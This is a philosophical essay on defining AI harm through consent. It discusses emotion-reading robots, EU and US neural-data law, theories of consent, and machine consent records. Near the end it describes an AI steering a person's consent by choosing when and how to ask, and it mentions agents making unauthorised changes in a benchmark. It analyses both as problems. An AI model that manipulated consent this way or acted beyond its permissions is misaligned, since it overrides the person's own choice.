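Ruth may put on a cheerful face before her brother comes downstairs because she doesn't want to talk about what is upsetting her. A machine that detects she is upset takes away her choice to hide it, whatever it does next. A commentary in EUobserver describes emotion recognition as an intrusion into the personal space of the mind and argues that the problem goes beyond the usual privacy concerns about identity and valid consent.

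Lawmakers seem to share some of this unease. When a campaigner proposed a state law on brain data, the legislator he approached asked, "Who would be against people owning their own brain data?" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that California's bill passed by 38 votes to 0 and 76 to 0. Those votes concerned recordings of the nervous system, so they are weaker evidence of unease about a camera pointed at a face.

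People also read one another's faces all day without permission. If Ruth's brother notices at breakfast that she is sad, he has done nothing wrong. But Ruth can see him looking, he will forget most of what he sees, and he can't compare her face with how it looked on a thousand earlier mornings or send the result to a company. This suggests that many people object to the secrecy, storage and use of such readings, not only to the inference itself.

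### Three ways to repair the definition

The most direct repair adds a fourth term to the formula:

> Harm(*a*, *p*) ⟺ [Body(*a*, *p*) ∨ Mind(*a*, *p*) ∨ Surroundings(*a*, *p*) ∨ Access(*a*, *p*)] ∧ ¬Consent(*p*, *a*)

Access(*a*, *p*) means act *a* gives someone other than *p* new information about *p*'s mental state. This covers the robot's silent reading, but also the brother's glance at breakfast. A robot that heard Ruth sobbing in the next room would count as harming her by realising she was upset.

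Critch's mathematics suggests a narrower version, in which a designer could count only information taken directly from a person's inside, as in a brain scan. Reading Ruth's expression would not count, because her expression is part of her active boundary, the layer through which her inside normally influences the world. This version would clear the brother, but it would also clear a camera that inferred far more from Ruth's face than she meant to show.

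Another repair keeps the formula unchanged and counts only what someone later does with the inference. SCSP, an American technology-policy organisation, takes roughly this approach in a list of possible harms and benefits of AI. It includes reading facial expressions and body language as a harm when the purpose is to intrude on, harass or manipulate someone, and as a benefit when it helps with, for example, managing children's pain. Under this repair, the robot can infer anything and keep the results for years without this counting as harm. The repair also misses some uses of the inference. If an insurer quietly leaves Ruth off a list for a cheaper offer, nothing about her changes unless the change is measured against the offer she would otherwise have received.

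A designer could instead cover this with a separate privacy rule. The reading would then wrong Ruth without harming her, just as borrowing the bicycle, on a welfare account, wrongs its owner without harming them. SCSP's list also has a separate entry for collecting data without consent. But a machine instructed only to avoid harm could then read everyone's face, so the privacy rule would need as much force as the rule against harm.

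The table applies the three repairs, assuming that Ruth has consented to none of these acts.

| What happens | Access counts as harm | Only later use counts | Separate privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot infers that Ruth is sad and deletes the inference | Harm | No harm | No harm, perhaps a breach of privacy |
| The robot stores the inference and nobody ever looks at it | Harm | No harm | No harm, probably a breach of privacy |
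| A shop uses it to sell her something while she is low | Harm | Harm | The sales pitch is a harm and the reading a breach |
| Her brother notices at breakfast | Harm, unless only direct access counts | No harm | Neither |

The privacy rule gives the most natural results because it can treat a brother and a database differently. It also avoids a logical problem that the access clause creates.

### The circle

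Suppose the robot wants to read Ruth's mood, so it asks for permission. She says, "Oh, go on then." The robot has to work out whether she understood the question and whether she was agreeing, joking or talking to someone else. The answer tells the robot something about her mind, so under the access clause it needed her consent to interpret the reply. It can't find out whether she gave that consent without interpreting something else she said or did, which also requires consent, so the clause leaves it no permitted way to start.

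The obvious solution is to exempt whatever people deliberately communicate. When Ruth answers the robot, she wants it to understand her, so interpreting her answer reveals nothing she was trying to keep private. The robot would be allowed to interpret her words, nods and signatures, but not her pulse, tone of voice or small facial movements.

This removes most of the circularity, but the robot still has to recognise which sounds Ruth means for it. An agreed signal makes that easier. Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a study of four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes implanted in their brains. The participants imagined saying sentences, and a computer decoded the words from a vocabulary of 125,000, getting about 74 per cent of them right in the best case. It could also detect numbers that participants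 were silently counting, although nobody had told them to say the numbers in their heads.

To keep such thoughts private, the researchers set the decoder to start only after a participant imagined a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. The computer still had to process brain signals to detect the password, so it did some reading before it had permission. A workable exemption would allow only the interpretation needed to recognise a request or an answer, and would require the machine to discard everything else.

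The exemption has a serious drawback because it covers only what a person deliberately communicates. Suppose Ruth's nephew stands beside her chair and tells the robot to give her a sedative. The robot asks whether she agrees. She says yes, but her voice shakes and she keeps glancing at him. She didn't deliberately communicate her fear, so the robot may use only her yes, and it gives her the sedative. A good nurse would stop and ask the nephew to leave the room.

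One compromise lets involuntary signs count against permission but never in favour of it. The robot could refuse to act if Ruth said yes but looked frightened, but it couldn't treat a relaxed face as a yes. This protects Ruth better than ignoring her fear would. But the robot would still be reading her mental state without her consent, so anyone who adopts the compromise accepts that a machine may sometimes do this.

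### How accurately machines read people

The compromise also depends on how well the robot recognises fear. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who say yes are under threat, and that a detector flags 80 per cent of them but also 10 per cent of everyone else. It flags 16 people under threat and 98 who are not:

> 16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

About six in seven alarms are false, and the detector misses four people under threat. These errors would be unacceptable if each alarm led to a call to the police, but they may be tolerable if the robot only waits until Ruth is alone and asks again.

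Language models do well on written tests of emotion. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81 per cent on five standard multiple-choice tests, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The test-taker reads about a situation and chooses, for instance, what the person in it probably feels or what response would help. But each question includes the relevant facts and has an agreed answer, neither of which is available in Ruth's kitchen.

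Tests on faces are closer to the robot's task. Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of general purpose large language models in identifying human facial emotions*, showed three models 672 photographs of actors making set expressions. The two better models gave the intended label roughly 85 per cent of the time, about as well as people do. The models often labelled fear as surprise, and a robot that made this mistake could miss that someone had said yes out of fear. Newer models may make it less often, but a higher score on the same photographs would still show only that a model can name the expression an actor was asked to pose, not that it can tell when Ruth is smiling because she is frightened.

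Some critics reject emotion recognition altogether. Marda and Jakubowska, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, call it scientifically dubious and its foundations discriminatory and pseudo-scientific. Recital 44, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, expresses similar doubts in milder terms. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*).

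Inaccuracy is a good reason to restrict these systems now, but it can't be the whole objection to reading Ruth's mind without permission. If it were, the objection would weaken as the technology improved, but for many people it would grow stronger.

### Europe's ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for consent and applies regardless of what an employer does with the inference. Within its scope, it therefore resembles the access clause without the words "and they have not consented".

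The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, however, that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It does not cover inferring emotion from written text, and apparently does not cover inferring intentions. The Act lists sadness as an emotion but treats pain and fatigue as physical states. The European Commission's guidelines also distinguish an expression from the emotion behind it. A system may detect that someone is smiling but may not conclude that she is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

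The same software can be lawful to use on one person in a conversation but not on the other. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions from their voices, which the ban doesn't cover. Tracking its staff this way would normally be illegal. In Ruth's home, the Act treats the robot's reading of her face as high-risk but doesn't prohibit it. But the guidelines define a workplace as any space where people work, so the robot probably isn't allowed to read the mood of a paid carer who visits her.

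The difference is due to unequal power. An employee may fear for her job if she refuses to let her employer's camera read her face, so her agreement is weak evidence of what she wants. Hungary's data protection authority reasoned similarly in the Budapest Bank case of 2022, before the Act existed. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate.

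The ban makes it harder to detect when someone agrees out of fear. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the guidelines count fear among the emotions the ban covers. If a warehouse robot asks a worker whether it may strap a lifting frame to her body, it generally may not check her face for fear before accepting her answer. The safety exception might allow the check, but the guidelines limit that exception to protecting life and health. The ban therefore restricts the check in the places where people are most likely to agree out of fear. An employer can still reduce the pressure in other ways, such as letting workers refuse in private and without giving a reason.

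### Neural data in the United States

American state laws on reading mental states mostly require consent. They focus on recordings of the nervous system, so they don't cover most of what Ruth's robot does. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four of these laws, and two more followed in 2026. The last column of the table below shows how each law's definition applies to the robot's camera.

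| State | What the law covers | Does it cover sadness inferred from a face? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if used to identify someone | Probably not |
| California | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | No, it excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | The same measurements, and other data associated with neural activity | No, it excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate |
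| Connecticut | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord only | Probably not |
| Vermont | Unauthorised access to "brain activity", not yet defined | Unclear |
| Delaware | Neural data, and inferences that reveal a protected category | Only if the inference reveals such a category |

Montana's law has the most detailed requirements. According to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), the law requires express consent to collect neural data and to use it in marketing or research. But Victory points out that the law amends a genetic privacy act and keeps that act's definition of a regulated company, so it may apply only to businesses that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data.

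Victory's main criticism concerns the exclusions. If a company infers someone's emotional state from her heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech, the result may reveal more than a recording from her nerves. A law that protects the recording but not the inference makes protection depend on the method of measurement. Yet a law covering every product of the nervous system would also cover typing, since nerves move the fingers. The bare definition of harm was too broad in the same way, because it covered releasing carbon dioxide and striking matches.

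Delaware's law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to dealing with this. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) explains that an inference drawn from other data becomes sensitive when someone uses it to reveal a sensitive category. Inferring from Ruth's face that she was pregnant would qualify, but a bad mood isn't obviously in any of the categories.

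The Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026) has the broadest and vaguest language. It recognises a right to protection from unauthorised access to a person's brain activity and from manipulation of it. The right therefore covers both reading and changing a mind, as the access clause would. However, a state advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions of the terms. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists the bill among those that would let individuals sue, but the text that passed gives them no right to do so.

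### Chile and UNESCO

Chile's Supreme Court has applied a consent requirement to a headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought the headset from the American company Emotiv. He accepted the company's terms, then complained that it was keeping his data for research.

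In August 2023 the court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The company had argued that the data, once anonymised, were statistics it could use freely. The court held that Emotiv needed his express consent before using the data for research, and that buying and using the product didn't count as giving it. Girardi didn't have to show that the headset changed his brain or left him worse off, so the case fits a privacy rule better than either the bare definition or a welfare account.

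UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding. Unlike most of the American laws, it covers indirect evidence of mental states. A summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. Under the recommendation, governments should require an explicit opt-in, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects or shares such data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies.

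At work, the recommendation allows neurotechnology if employees opt in freely and can opt out at any time. The EU ban is stricter about emotions, because it applies even when the employee agrees. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* also mentions a proposed ban on using neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep. The recommendation therefore combines two of the repairs, requiring permission for access and forbidding some uses outright.

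### Simulating a person

All these rules assume that a reading reveals only part of a person's mind. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin considers revealing all of it, and suggests that other people are sovereign from an observer's perspective only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. On this view, if the observer had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign from the observer's perspective, and the idea of a boundary would no longer hold.

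This is plausible as a remark about prediction. A boundary is useful to an observer partly because it marks off something the observer can't see into. Critch's measure of outward leakage is how much knowing Ruth's inside would improve a forecast of the outside world for someone who already knew everything outside her. Once an exact copy of her brain is running on a computer, the copy is part of the outside, so the original adds nothing to the forecast and the measured leak is zero for as long as the copy stays accurate. The formula could register the scan itself, but afterwards it would give the strange result that Ruth's thoughts are perfectly private.

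It is much less convincing as a claim about what anyone may do to her. If Ruth's brother knows that she always orders soup, he still has to let her order. Better predictions don't transfer the decision to him, and it is hard to see why perfect ones would. Lakin was replying to davidad, whose proposal fits this view better. Davidad suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in the world, then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI system could predict them so well that it would be more natural to model them as the computer-run characters in a video game.

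The knowledge does give the system power over Ruth. It could try a thousand wordings of a request on the copy and then use the one that worked on her. It could also ask the copy whether Ruth would agree to something, and never ask Ruth. A doctor might similarly predict an unconscious patient's choice, but Ruth is awake and can answer for herself.

None of this changes Ruth until the system acts on what it has learned, so the bare definition permits the simulation itself. But if the copy is detailed enough to have experiences of its own, every question put to it changes a mind without consent. The definition might then forbid the simulation for the copy's sake, but it would still not protect Ruth.

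Suppose Ruth agrees to a scan because of her headaches, and a company later uses the images to build the simulation without touching or measuring her again. On the Chilean court's reasoning, the company would need her consent for this second use. An access clause or a privacy rule would also protect her if it covered the use of the images as well as the scan.

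## What counts as permission

A company needs Ruth's consent to reuse her scan, and a robot needs her consent to give her an injection. Philosophers disagree about what Ruth has to do to consent. Some think she only has to decide to allow the act, while others think she also has to communicate that decision.

### A decision or a signal

The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold that consent is a state of mind. For Hurd, a person consents to an act when she intends the other person to do it. Alexander (2014) holds in *The Ontology of Consent* that a person consents when she waives her objection to the act, and that whatever she says or does is only evidence of the waiver. An argument from autonomy supports their view. If consent matters because it gives people control over their own boundaries, they have the most control when they can permit an act just by choosing to.

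The philosopher Tom Dougherty disagrees. In a 2015 article, he argued that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high, it must be communication. *Does morally valid consent require communication?* (Smith 2024) summarises one of his reasons. If somebody acts without Ruth's consent, she should be able to confront him and expect him to make amends. For that to work, both must believe that she didn't consent, and each must believe that the other believes it. People normally need to communicate to reach this common belief.

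Dougherty also compared consenting to promising, which requires communication. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree that promises must be communicated but deny that consent must be. A defender of their view can add that the need for accountability explains why people ought to announce their consent, but not why they would have to announce it in order to consent.

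Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, gives a different reason for making consent public. He imagines a woman, Mary, who can put up a barrier at will to stop her husband, Ted, from touching her. Ted doesn't care whether she consents. Mary has complete control over whether he touches her and can decide whether his touch would wrong her, but something is still missing from their marriage. Healey concludes that consent gives people both control and a shared understanding that each is guided by what the other has decided.

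He therefore proposes that an act counts as consent only if both people can observe it and both know this. He compares it to a traffic light that two people can see, each knowing that the other sees it too. He doesn't require them to actually reach a shared understanding, because neither can check what the other is thinking.

Healey's main examples are friends and sexual partners, and he allows that shared understanding may matter less in business. It is also unclear whether anyone can have this kind of relationship with a robot. But he discusses another argument, from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, that applies more easily to machines. If a surgeon's right to operate depended on a patient's private wishes, she would always risk operating without that right, because the patient might be mistaken or lying about those wishes. Public signs of consent let the surgeon find out what she may do,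 and a robot needs such signs at least as much as she does.

Healey leaves open whether a futuristic brain scanner could make someone's consent public without any communication. But his condition isn't met if Ruth's robot secretly infers from her face that she is willing, because she doesn't know that it can observe her willingness.

In *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (2022), Keiser argues that each side has identified a different wrong. Acting against someone's will can wrong her, and so can running an unjustified risk of doing so. It is wrong to blow up a building without checking whether anyone is inside, even if it turns out to be empty. A person's consenting state of mind removes the objection that an act goes against her will, while her consenting behaviour removes the objection about risk. Alexander and his co-authors would say that a man who runs the risk and gets lucky is culpable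 but hasn't wronged anybody. Keiser replies that the woman he endangered has a complaint against him.

### The woman who held up her arm

In 1891 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts had to decide, in *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.*, whether a ship's surgeon had assaulted a passenger by vaccinating her. Mary O'Brien was emigrating from Queenstown, in Ireland, to Boston. Emigrants needed a certificate of protection against smallpox to land there without delay. Those without one faced quarantine or vaccination by the port's doctor. Notices in several languages explained this and offered vaccination on board.

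About 200 women gathered below deck, and O'Brien understood from talking to them that the surgeon was going to vaccinate them. She stood about 15 feet away and watched them file past him. When her turn came, she showed him her arm. He said it had no mark and she should be vaccinated. She told him she had been vaccinated before and it had left no mark. By her own account, she then held up her arm, nobody touched her, and she didn't tell him she objected. She took the certificate and used it at quarantine.

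O'Brien sued the shipping company and lost. The court held that if her behaviour indicated consent, the surgeon's act was lawful "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been", because he could be guided only by what she did and showed. The court didn't decide what her feelings were, so the table covers two possible versions of the case.

| | State-of-mind view | Behavioural view | Keiser's view |
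|---|---|---|---|
| She held up her arm but was unwilling | No consent, though the surgeon was not to blame | Consent, unless a matching attitude is also necessary | He acted against her will but ran no unjustified risk |
| She was willing but gave no sign of it | Consent | No consent | He ran an unjustified risk but did not act against her will |

People who think consent is a state of mind can disagree about whether the unwilling passenger consented, because they differ on which state counts. Peter Westen, one of Alexander's co-authors, counts acquiescence as consent. On his view, O'Brien consented if she disliked the idea but decided to go along with it to avoid a delay.

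The second version seems to count against the behavioural view, because it seems harsh to condemn someone for doing what the other person wanted. Dougherty (2019) replies in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* that wrongs come in degrees. Acting without any sign of consent is wrong, but it is much worse if the act is also against the person's will. This is a good reply for a theory of wrongs, but it doesn't work for the bare definition, which has no degrees of harm.

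Keiser's view supports the earlier compromise, in which a robot needs a clear yes but treats signs of unwillingness as a reason to stop. O'Brien's remark about her earlier vaccination was at least a hint of doubt. A surgeon with a long queue of passengers might miss it, but a robot with one patient can ask whether she would rather not have the injection.

### When consent fails

Saying yes does not always count as permission. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, by the philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum, defines valid consent to an act as anything a person does that waives her right against that act. Whether she waives the right usually depends on the conditions below.

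| Condition | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Capacity | A patient who is confused after a head injury agrees to a risky treatment |
| Information | A surgeon gets a patient's agreement by lying about the risks of an operation |
| Voluntariness | A man hands over his car keys because a robber is holding a knife to his throat |
| Scope | A customer lets a hairdresser touch her hair, and he starts to massage her shoulders |
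| Power to withdraw | The customer tells the hairdresser to stop, and he goes on cutting |

The conditions overlap. The surgeon's lie deprives the patient of information, but it arguably also makes his decision less voluntary, because the surgeon has steered it. If a designer gave the robot a separate test for each condition, some failures would probably trigger two tests and others would trigger none.

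Someone who has good reason to doubt that a condition for permission is met should check. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) describes a woman who asks a friend for a favour just as a loud train passes. The friend nods politely but may not have heard the question, so the woman should ask again. A robot that asks Ruth about an injection while the vacuum cleaner is running should also ask again.

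Scope is harder to check, because people rarely spell out everything they are allowing. Suppose a woman lends you her summer house, and you wonder whether you may bring your dog. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, uses this example to explain three possible rules:

- You may bring the dog if the owner intended to permit it.
- You may bring the dog if she intended to permit it and successfully communicated this to you.
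- You may bring the dog if the evidence sufficiently supports the conclusion that she meant to permit it, including any evidence you had a duty to collect.

Dougherty defends the rule based on evidence in *The Scope of Consent* (2021). Suppose the owner tells you to bring your dog, which she wrongly believes is a golden retriever. It is a Labrador, and she privately doesn't want a Labrador in the house. Her invitation still seems to cover your dog, although she never intended to let a Labrador in.

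Woodard objects that this rule is very hard to apply, because you have to work out which evidence both of you must reasonably accept, how much is at stake, and how much trouble you should take to find out more. This is a serious problem for a judge who has to settle the matter afterwards, but less so for a robot that can ask Ruth beforehand, as long as it doesn't ask so often that she gets tired of answering.

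### Lies about deal-breakers

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, uses lies that people tell to get someone into bed to examine how much a person has to know for her consent to be valid. Dougherty argues that lying about one's job, age or romantic intentions can be as destructive of consent as impersonating someone's spouse, although many people think that such lies are a minor wrong and impersonation a grave one.

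Dougherty argues that a lie invalidates consent to sex if it conceals a deal-breaker, a feature of the encounter that would make the other person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. Concealing a feature she merely dislikes isn't enough. Suppose you let someone dye your hair chestnut brown, and he knowingly uses pink dye. You didn't consent to that, because you permitted only brown dye. Dougherty explains this by the principle that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. Similarly, if a woman would never sleep with a soldier, and a soldier tells her he is a teacher, she hasn't consented to sex with him. Having sex with someone without valid consent is seriously wrong, so the soldier has done something seriously wrong.

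This should appeal to a defender of the permission view, because each person decides which facts matter to her. If the robot falsely tells Ruth, a vegetarian, that a capsule contains no gelatine, nobody else has to decide whether gelatine is important enough to count.

Bromwich and Millum agree that such lies invalidate consent, but they argue that Dougherty's explanation also rules out some valid consent. They use his example of Courtney, who lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Nobody has lied, but Dougherty's principle implies that Courtney didn't consent, because she didn't intend to admit Stalin's skis.

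Dougherty accepts this, but says that Candace has a full excuse if she took all reasonable measures to make sure that Courtney consented. Bromwich and Millum reply that reasonable measures would often be absurdly demanding. Suppose there are 100 facts about a man that might put off a woman he has just met, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being a deal-breaker. The chance that at least one of them is a deal-breaker is:

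> 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A doctor with a confused patient has to check whether the patient is capable of consenting, even if this takes hours and costs money. By the same standard, a couple would need to spend at least an hour discussing possible deal-breakers before having sex.

Dougherty's principle has two further problems. A man who hopes that sex will create a spiritual bond, and finds that it doesn't, may wish he had refused. The principle seems to treat his regret as a lack of consent. And a woman might refuse sex with a man if she learned one bad fact about him, but agree if she knew everything about him, because his good qualities would make up for it. It isn't clear why the first answer should decide whether she consented.

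Bromwich and Millum's explanation separates what the person asking for permission must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. A liar breaks the disclosure rules and so takes control of the decision. Candace concealed nothing, so Courtney kept control of her decision.

The disagreement affects the bare definition because the definition allows no excuses. Suppose the robot paints Ruth's bedroom at her request, and neither of them knows that the paint comes from a company she boycotts. On Dougherty's account, she didn't consent, so the robot has harmed her, however careful it was. On Bromwich and Millum's account, her consent can still be valid. Their account is more useful to a designer, because a robot can avoid lying but can't investigate every fact about the paint. The robot should still tell Ruth about any deal-breaker it knows of because, as Dougherty points out, silence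 can also deceive people who expect to be told.

### Express, implied, standing and hypothetical consent

Ruth can consent expressly, by saying or writing that she agrees. She can also consent by her conduct, as O'Brien did when she held up her arm. Lawyers call this implied consent. Standing consent is permission she gives in advance for a class of acts, without specifying each one. Hypothetical consent is what she would agree to if someone asked her.

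| Kind | Example | What the robot could safely do on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| Express | "Yes, give me the injection now" | Serious or irreversible acts, if she knows what they involve |
| Implied | She holds out her arm for the blood-pressure cuff | Brief, low-risk acts that she can see and stop |
| Standing | "Tidy my bedroom every morning" | Routine acts that the robot can undo |
| Hypothetical | She would probably like the window open | Choosing what to ask her |

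*O'Brien* would let a robot inject Ruth if she silently held out her arm. The table is stricter because the robot loses almost nothing by asking, while a misunderstanding could put an unwanted drug in her body. Silence without such a gesture is weaker than implied consent. Dougherty considers failure to protest too ambiguous to count as consent. A robot has even more reason for caution, since Ruth may not have noticed what it is about to do.

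Standing consent saves Ruth from repeating herself, but it can go out of date. She may have said yes to daily tidying when she was well, and may hate it now that she spends her mornings in bed. The robot can reduce this problem by giving such permissions an end date and asking again when her circumstances change.

Hypothetical consent isn't really consent, even if consent is a state of mind. If nobody has asked Ruth about the window and she hasn't thought about it, she has neither waived an objection nor formed an intention. As with the simulated copy of her brain, an accurate prediction of her answer doesn't replace the answer. The robot should use such predictions only to avoid bothering her with proposals she would certainly reject.

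### A consent record for a machine

A robot could store each permission as a record with six fields: the person who gave it, the act, its purpose, any conditions, the time when it expires, and whether the person has withdrawn it. It would then follow this rule:

The robot may perform an act only if every person whom the act would change has a record that covers the act and its purpose. When the robot acts, the record's conditions must hold, the record must not have expired, and the person must not have withdrawn it.

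The table shows a record for Ruth's injection, then two attempts to record what she means by "Do whatever you think best."

| Field | The injection | "Whatever you think best", taken literally | The same words, after the robot has asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |
| Act | One injection of a named drug in the left arm | Anything | Choosing and cooking dinner |
| Purpose | To treat her infection | Whatever the robot judges best | To feed her |
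| Conditions | She is awake and has heard about the side effects | None | No meat and no wine |
| Expires | Noon today | Never | Sunday night |
| Withdrawn? | No | No | No |

The literal record would permit the robot to sedate Ruth, sell her piano or flatter her into changing her will, provided it judged these acts best, so the consent clause would no longer protect her. The robot would also have to decide what is best for her, which requires the theory of welfare that the permission view was meant to avoid.

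The literal record is also a poor reading of what she said. In his dissertation, *Consent and Concepts*, Hodges (2020) argues that people always consent to one thing as opposed to certain alternatives, even if nobody mentions them. These alternatives often come from the conversation. If the robot has just asked whether Ruth wants soup or pasta, "whatever you think best" lets it choose between soup and pasta. If she says the same thing to a surgeon who has explained two ways of repairing her hip, she permits either operation but not a third.

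Ruth might say it without being asked a particular question, perhaps on her way to bed after a long day of questions. The robot should then take the narrowest plausible reading and tell her what it has recorded: "I'll choose your dinners until Sunday, without meat or wine." If she agrees, the permission also meets Healey's condition, because both the words and her reply are in the open. The record still covers only Ruth, so if her brother eats with her, the robot needs to ask him about his own dinner.

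The record works well for scope and withdrawal, because a machine can compare an act with a description and check a date. The record can't establish capacity, information or voluntariness in the same way. The robot can note that it told Ruth about the side effects while her nephew stood beside her, but not whether she understood them or was afraid of him, so a complete record may describe a consent that was never valid.

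### Changing her mind halfway

Suppose Ruth asks the robot to cut down a tall tree in her garden, but shouts at the robot to stop when the saw is halfway through the trunk. The robot records that her permission has been withdrawn, and the rule forbids any further cutting, even though the half-cut tree may fall on somebody in the next high wind.

Ruth's withdrawal doesn't apply to the cuts the robot made before she shouted. She had consented to those, so under the bare definition they didn't harm her. After she shouts, anything the robot does to the tree needs new permission, including propping it up. The robot should stop the saw, keep people away and explain that it can either finish the job or brace the trunk and call a tree surgeon. Ruth can then consent to one of these, although she can no longer have an uncut tree, which is probably what she wants.

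If the tree falls before she answers, it is unclear whether the fall counts as harm under the definition. The robot made the cuts with her permission, but the tree falls after she has withdrawn it. Whether her consent covers the fall depends on whether a person consents to an act or to each change it causes, which is the ambiguity noted at the start.

The best time to deal with this is before the robot starts cutting. The robot could divide the job into stages and tell Ruth which cut is the last one the tree can safely recover from. It could also ask what she would want if she changed her mind after that cut. Her answer would go into a second record, which permits the robot only to make the tree safe.

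The same method would help a patient in surgery, who might agree beforehand that the surgeon may close the wound even if she later tells him to stop. But she may withdraw this permission too. Hodges gives a convincing counterexample to the idea that people must treat others only in ways they consent to: patients who withdraw consent in the middle of a painful operation. A surgeon who left the wound open because his patient screamed at him to go away would be following her latest instruction, but few people would think he had treated her well. One could say that pain had taken away her capacity to decide, but this won't be true of every patient who changes her mind.

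### Permission that nobody read

A robot that keeps such records will often ask Ruth for permission, and she may start to say yes without listening. Many people already accept terms of service without reading them.

Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that American law has come to rely more on consent over the past fifty years or so, while people have lost faith in what it can do. They call this loss of faith a crisis of legitimacy and attribute it to causes including unequal power, companies' superior information, and research showing that people make systematic mistakes in their choices. As far as they know, no survey has tracked public attitudes to consent over this period, so they infer the loss of faith from signs of discontent in many areas of law. Their evidence is therefore stronger on why a signature may mean little than on how many people have stopped trusting signatures.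 They conclude that changing the rules of consent usually won't be enough to protect vulnerable people, which suggests that a longer form wouldn't help Ruth much.

Permission requests from AI agents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent that manages Ruth's email and shopping sends her 100 requests, and she would refuse five of them if she read them properly. If she reads every request, she approves 95. If she reads only one in ten and approves the rest unread, she approves on average:

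> 100 − (5 × 0.1) = 99.5

These approvals include 4.5 of the five acts she would have refused. Each has a record with every field filled in, and the agent can truthfully report that she clicked "allow".

A user who approves 99.5 per cent of her agent's requests may have stopped reading them, or she may read them all and have an agent that rarely proposes anything foolish. To find out which, a company could include a few fake requests that no sensible user would accept, such as one to send her bank password to a stranger, and count how many she refuses. She would need to agree to this test beforehand, much as a stroke patient might agree to let a robot conceal his progress.

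Asking can still help. In the office benchmark described earlier, telling AI models to confirm before they acted reduced unauthorised changes by more than half. But a confirmation protects a real user only if she reads it, so an agent should save its questions for acts that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. It could handle the rest under standing consents, although each act that Ruth adds to these brings them closer to "whatever you think best". A weekly list of what the agent did under each consent would let her see how much they had come to cover and withdraw any she no longer wanted.

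## Consent that the AI can influence

After a year in Ruth's house, the robot has a record of every answer she has given it. Suppose the record shows that she refuses most requests before breakfast and accepts most of them over afternoon tea. She will refuse a sleeping pill if the robot offers it before breakfast and accept the same pill at tea. The robot has to ask at some time, and its choice of time determines her answer.

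In *Consent across power differentials*, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar (2024) asked how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a lot of control. The powerful party can manipulate any sign that it is respecting those wishes, even by accident. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different situations. If she leaves a picture book on the sofa, the child will ask for a story, and if she leaves a tablet there, he will ask for a cartoon. Either way, she can truthfully report that she gave him what he asked for.

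A surgeon deciding which survival figure to give first seldom knows what a particular patient will decide. But the better a system can predict Ruth's response to each framing, the closer it comes to choosing her answer when it chooses the framing. The robot can then control whether she consents, which the bare definition treats as a fact that the robot only checks before it acts.

Tossing a coin between breakfast and tea would take the choice away from the robot, but the choice would then depend on chance rather than on Ruth. A better test would count her yes only if she would also have said yes at other reasonable times and to other reasonable wordings. That would rule out the pill. However, somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and the robot would have to either ask her repeatedly or rely on its own predictions of her answers.

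Kumar thought a hard problem remains even if the powerful party sincerely cares about the other's autonomy, unlike advertisers and colonisers, who use their power mostly for their own ends. The powerful party's advantage may come from intelligence, speed or private knowledge as well as physical force. Kumar also thought a single round of discussion and agreement is too simple a model, because people need room to change their minds and to object to things they couldn't foresee.

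### Should the powerful party give up its power?

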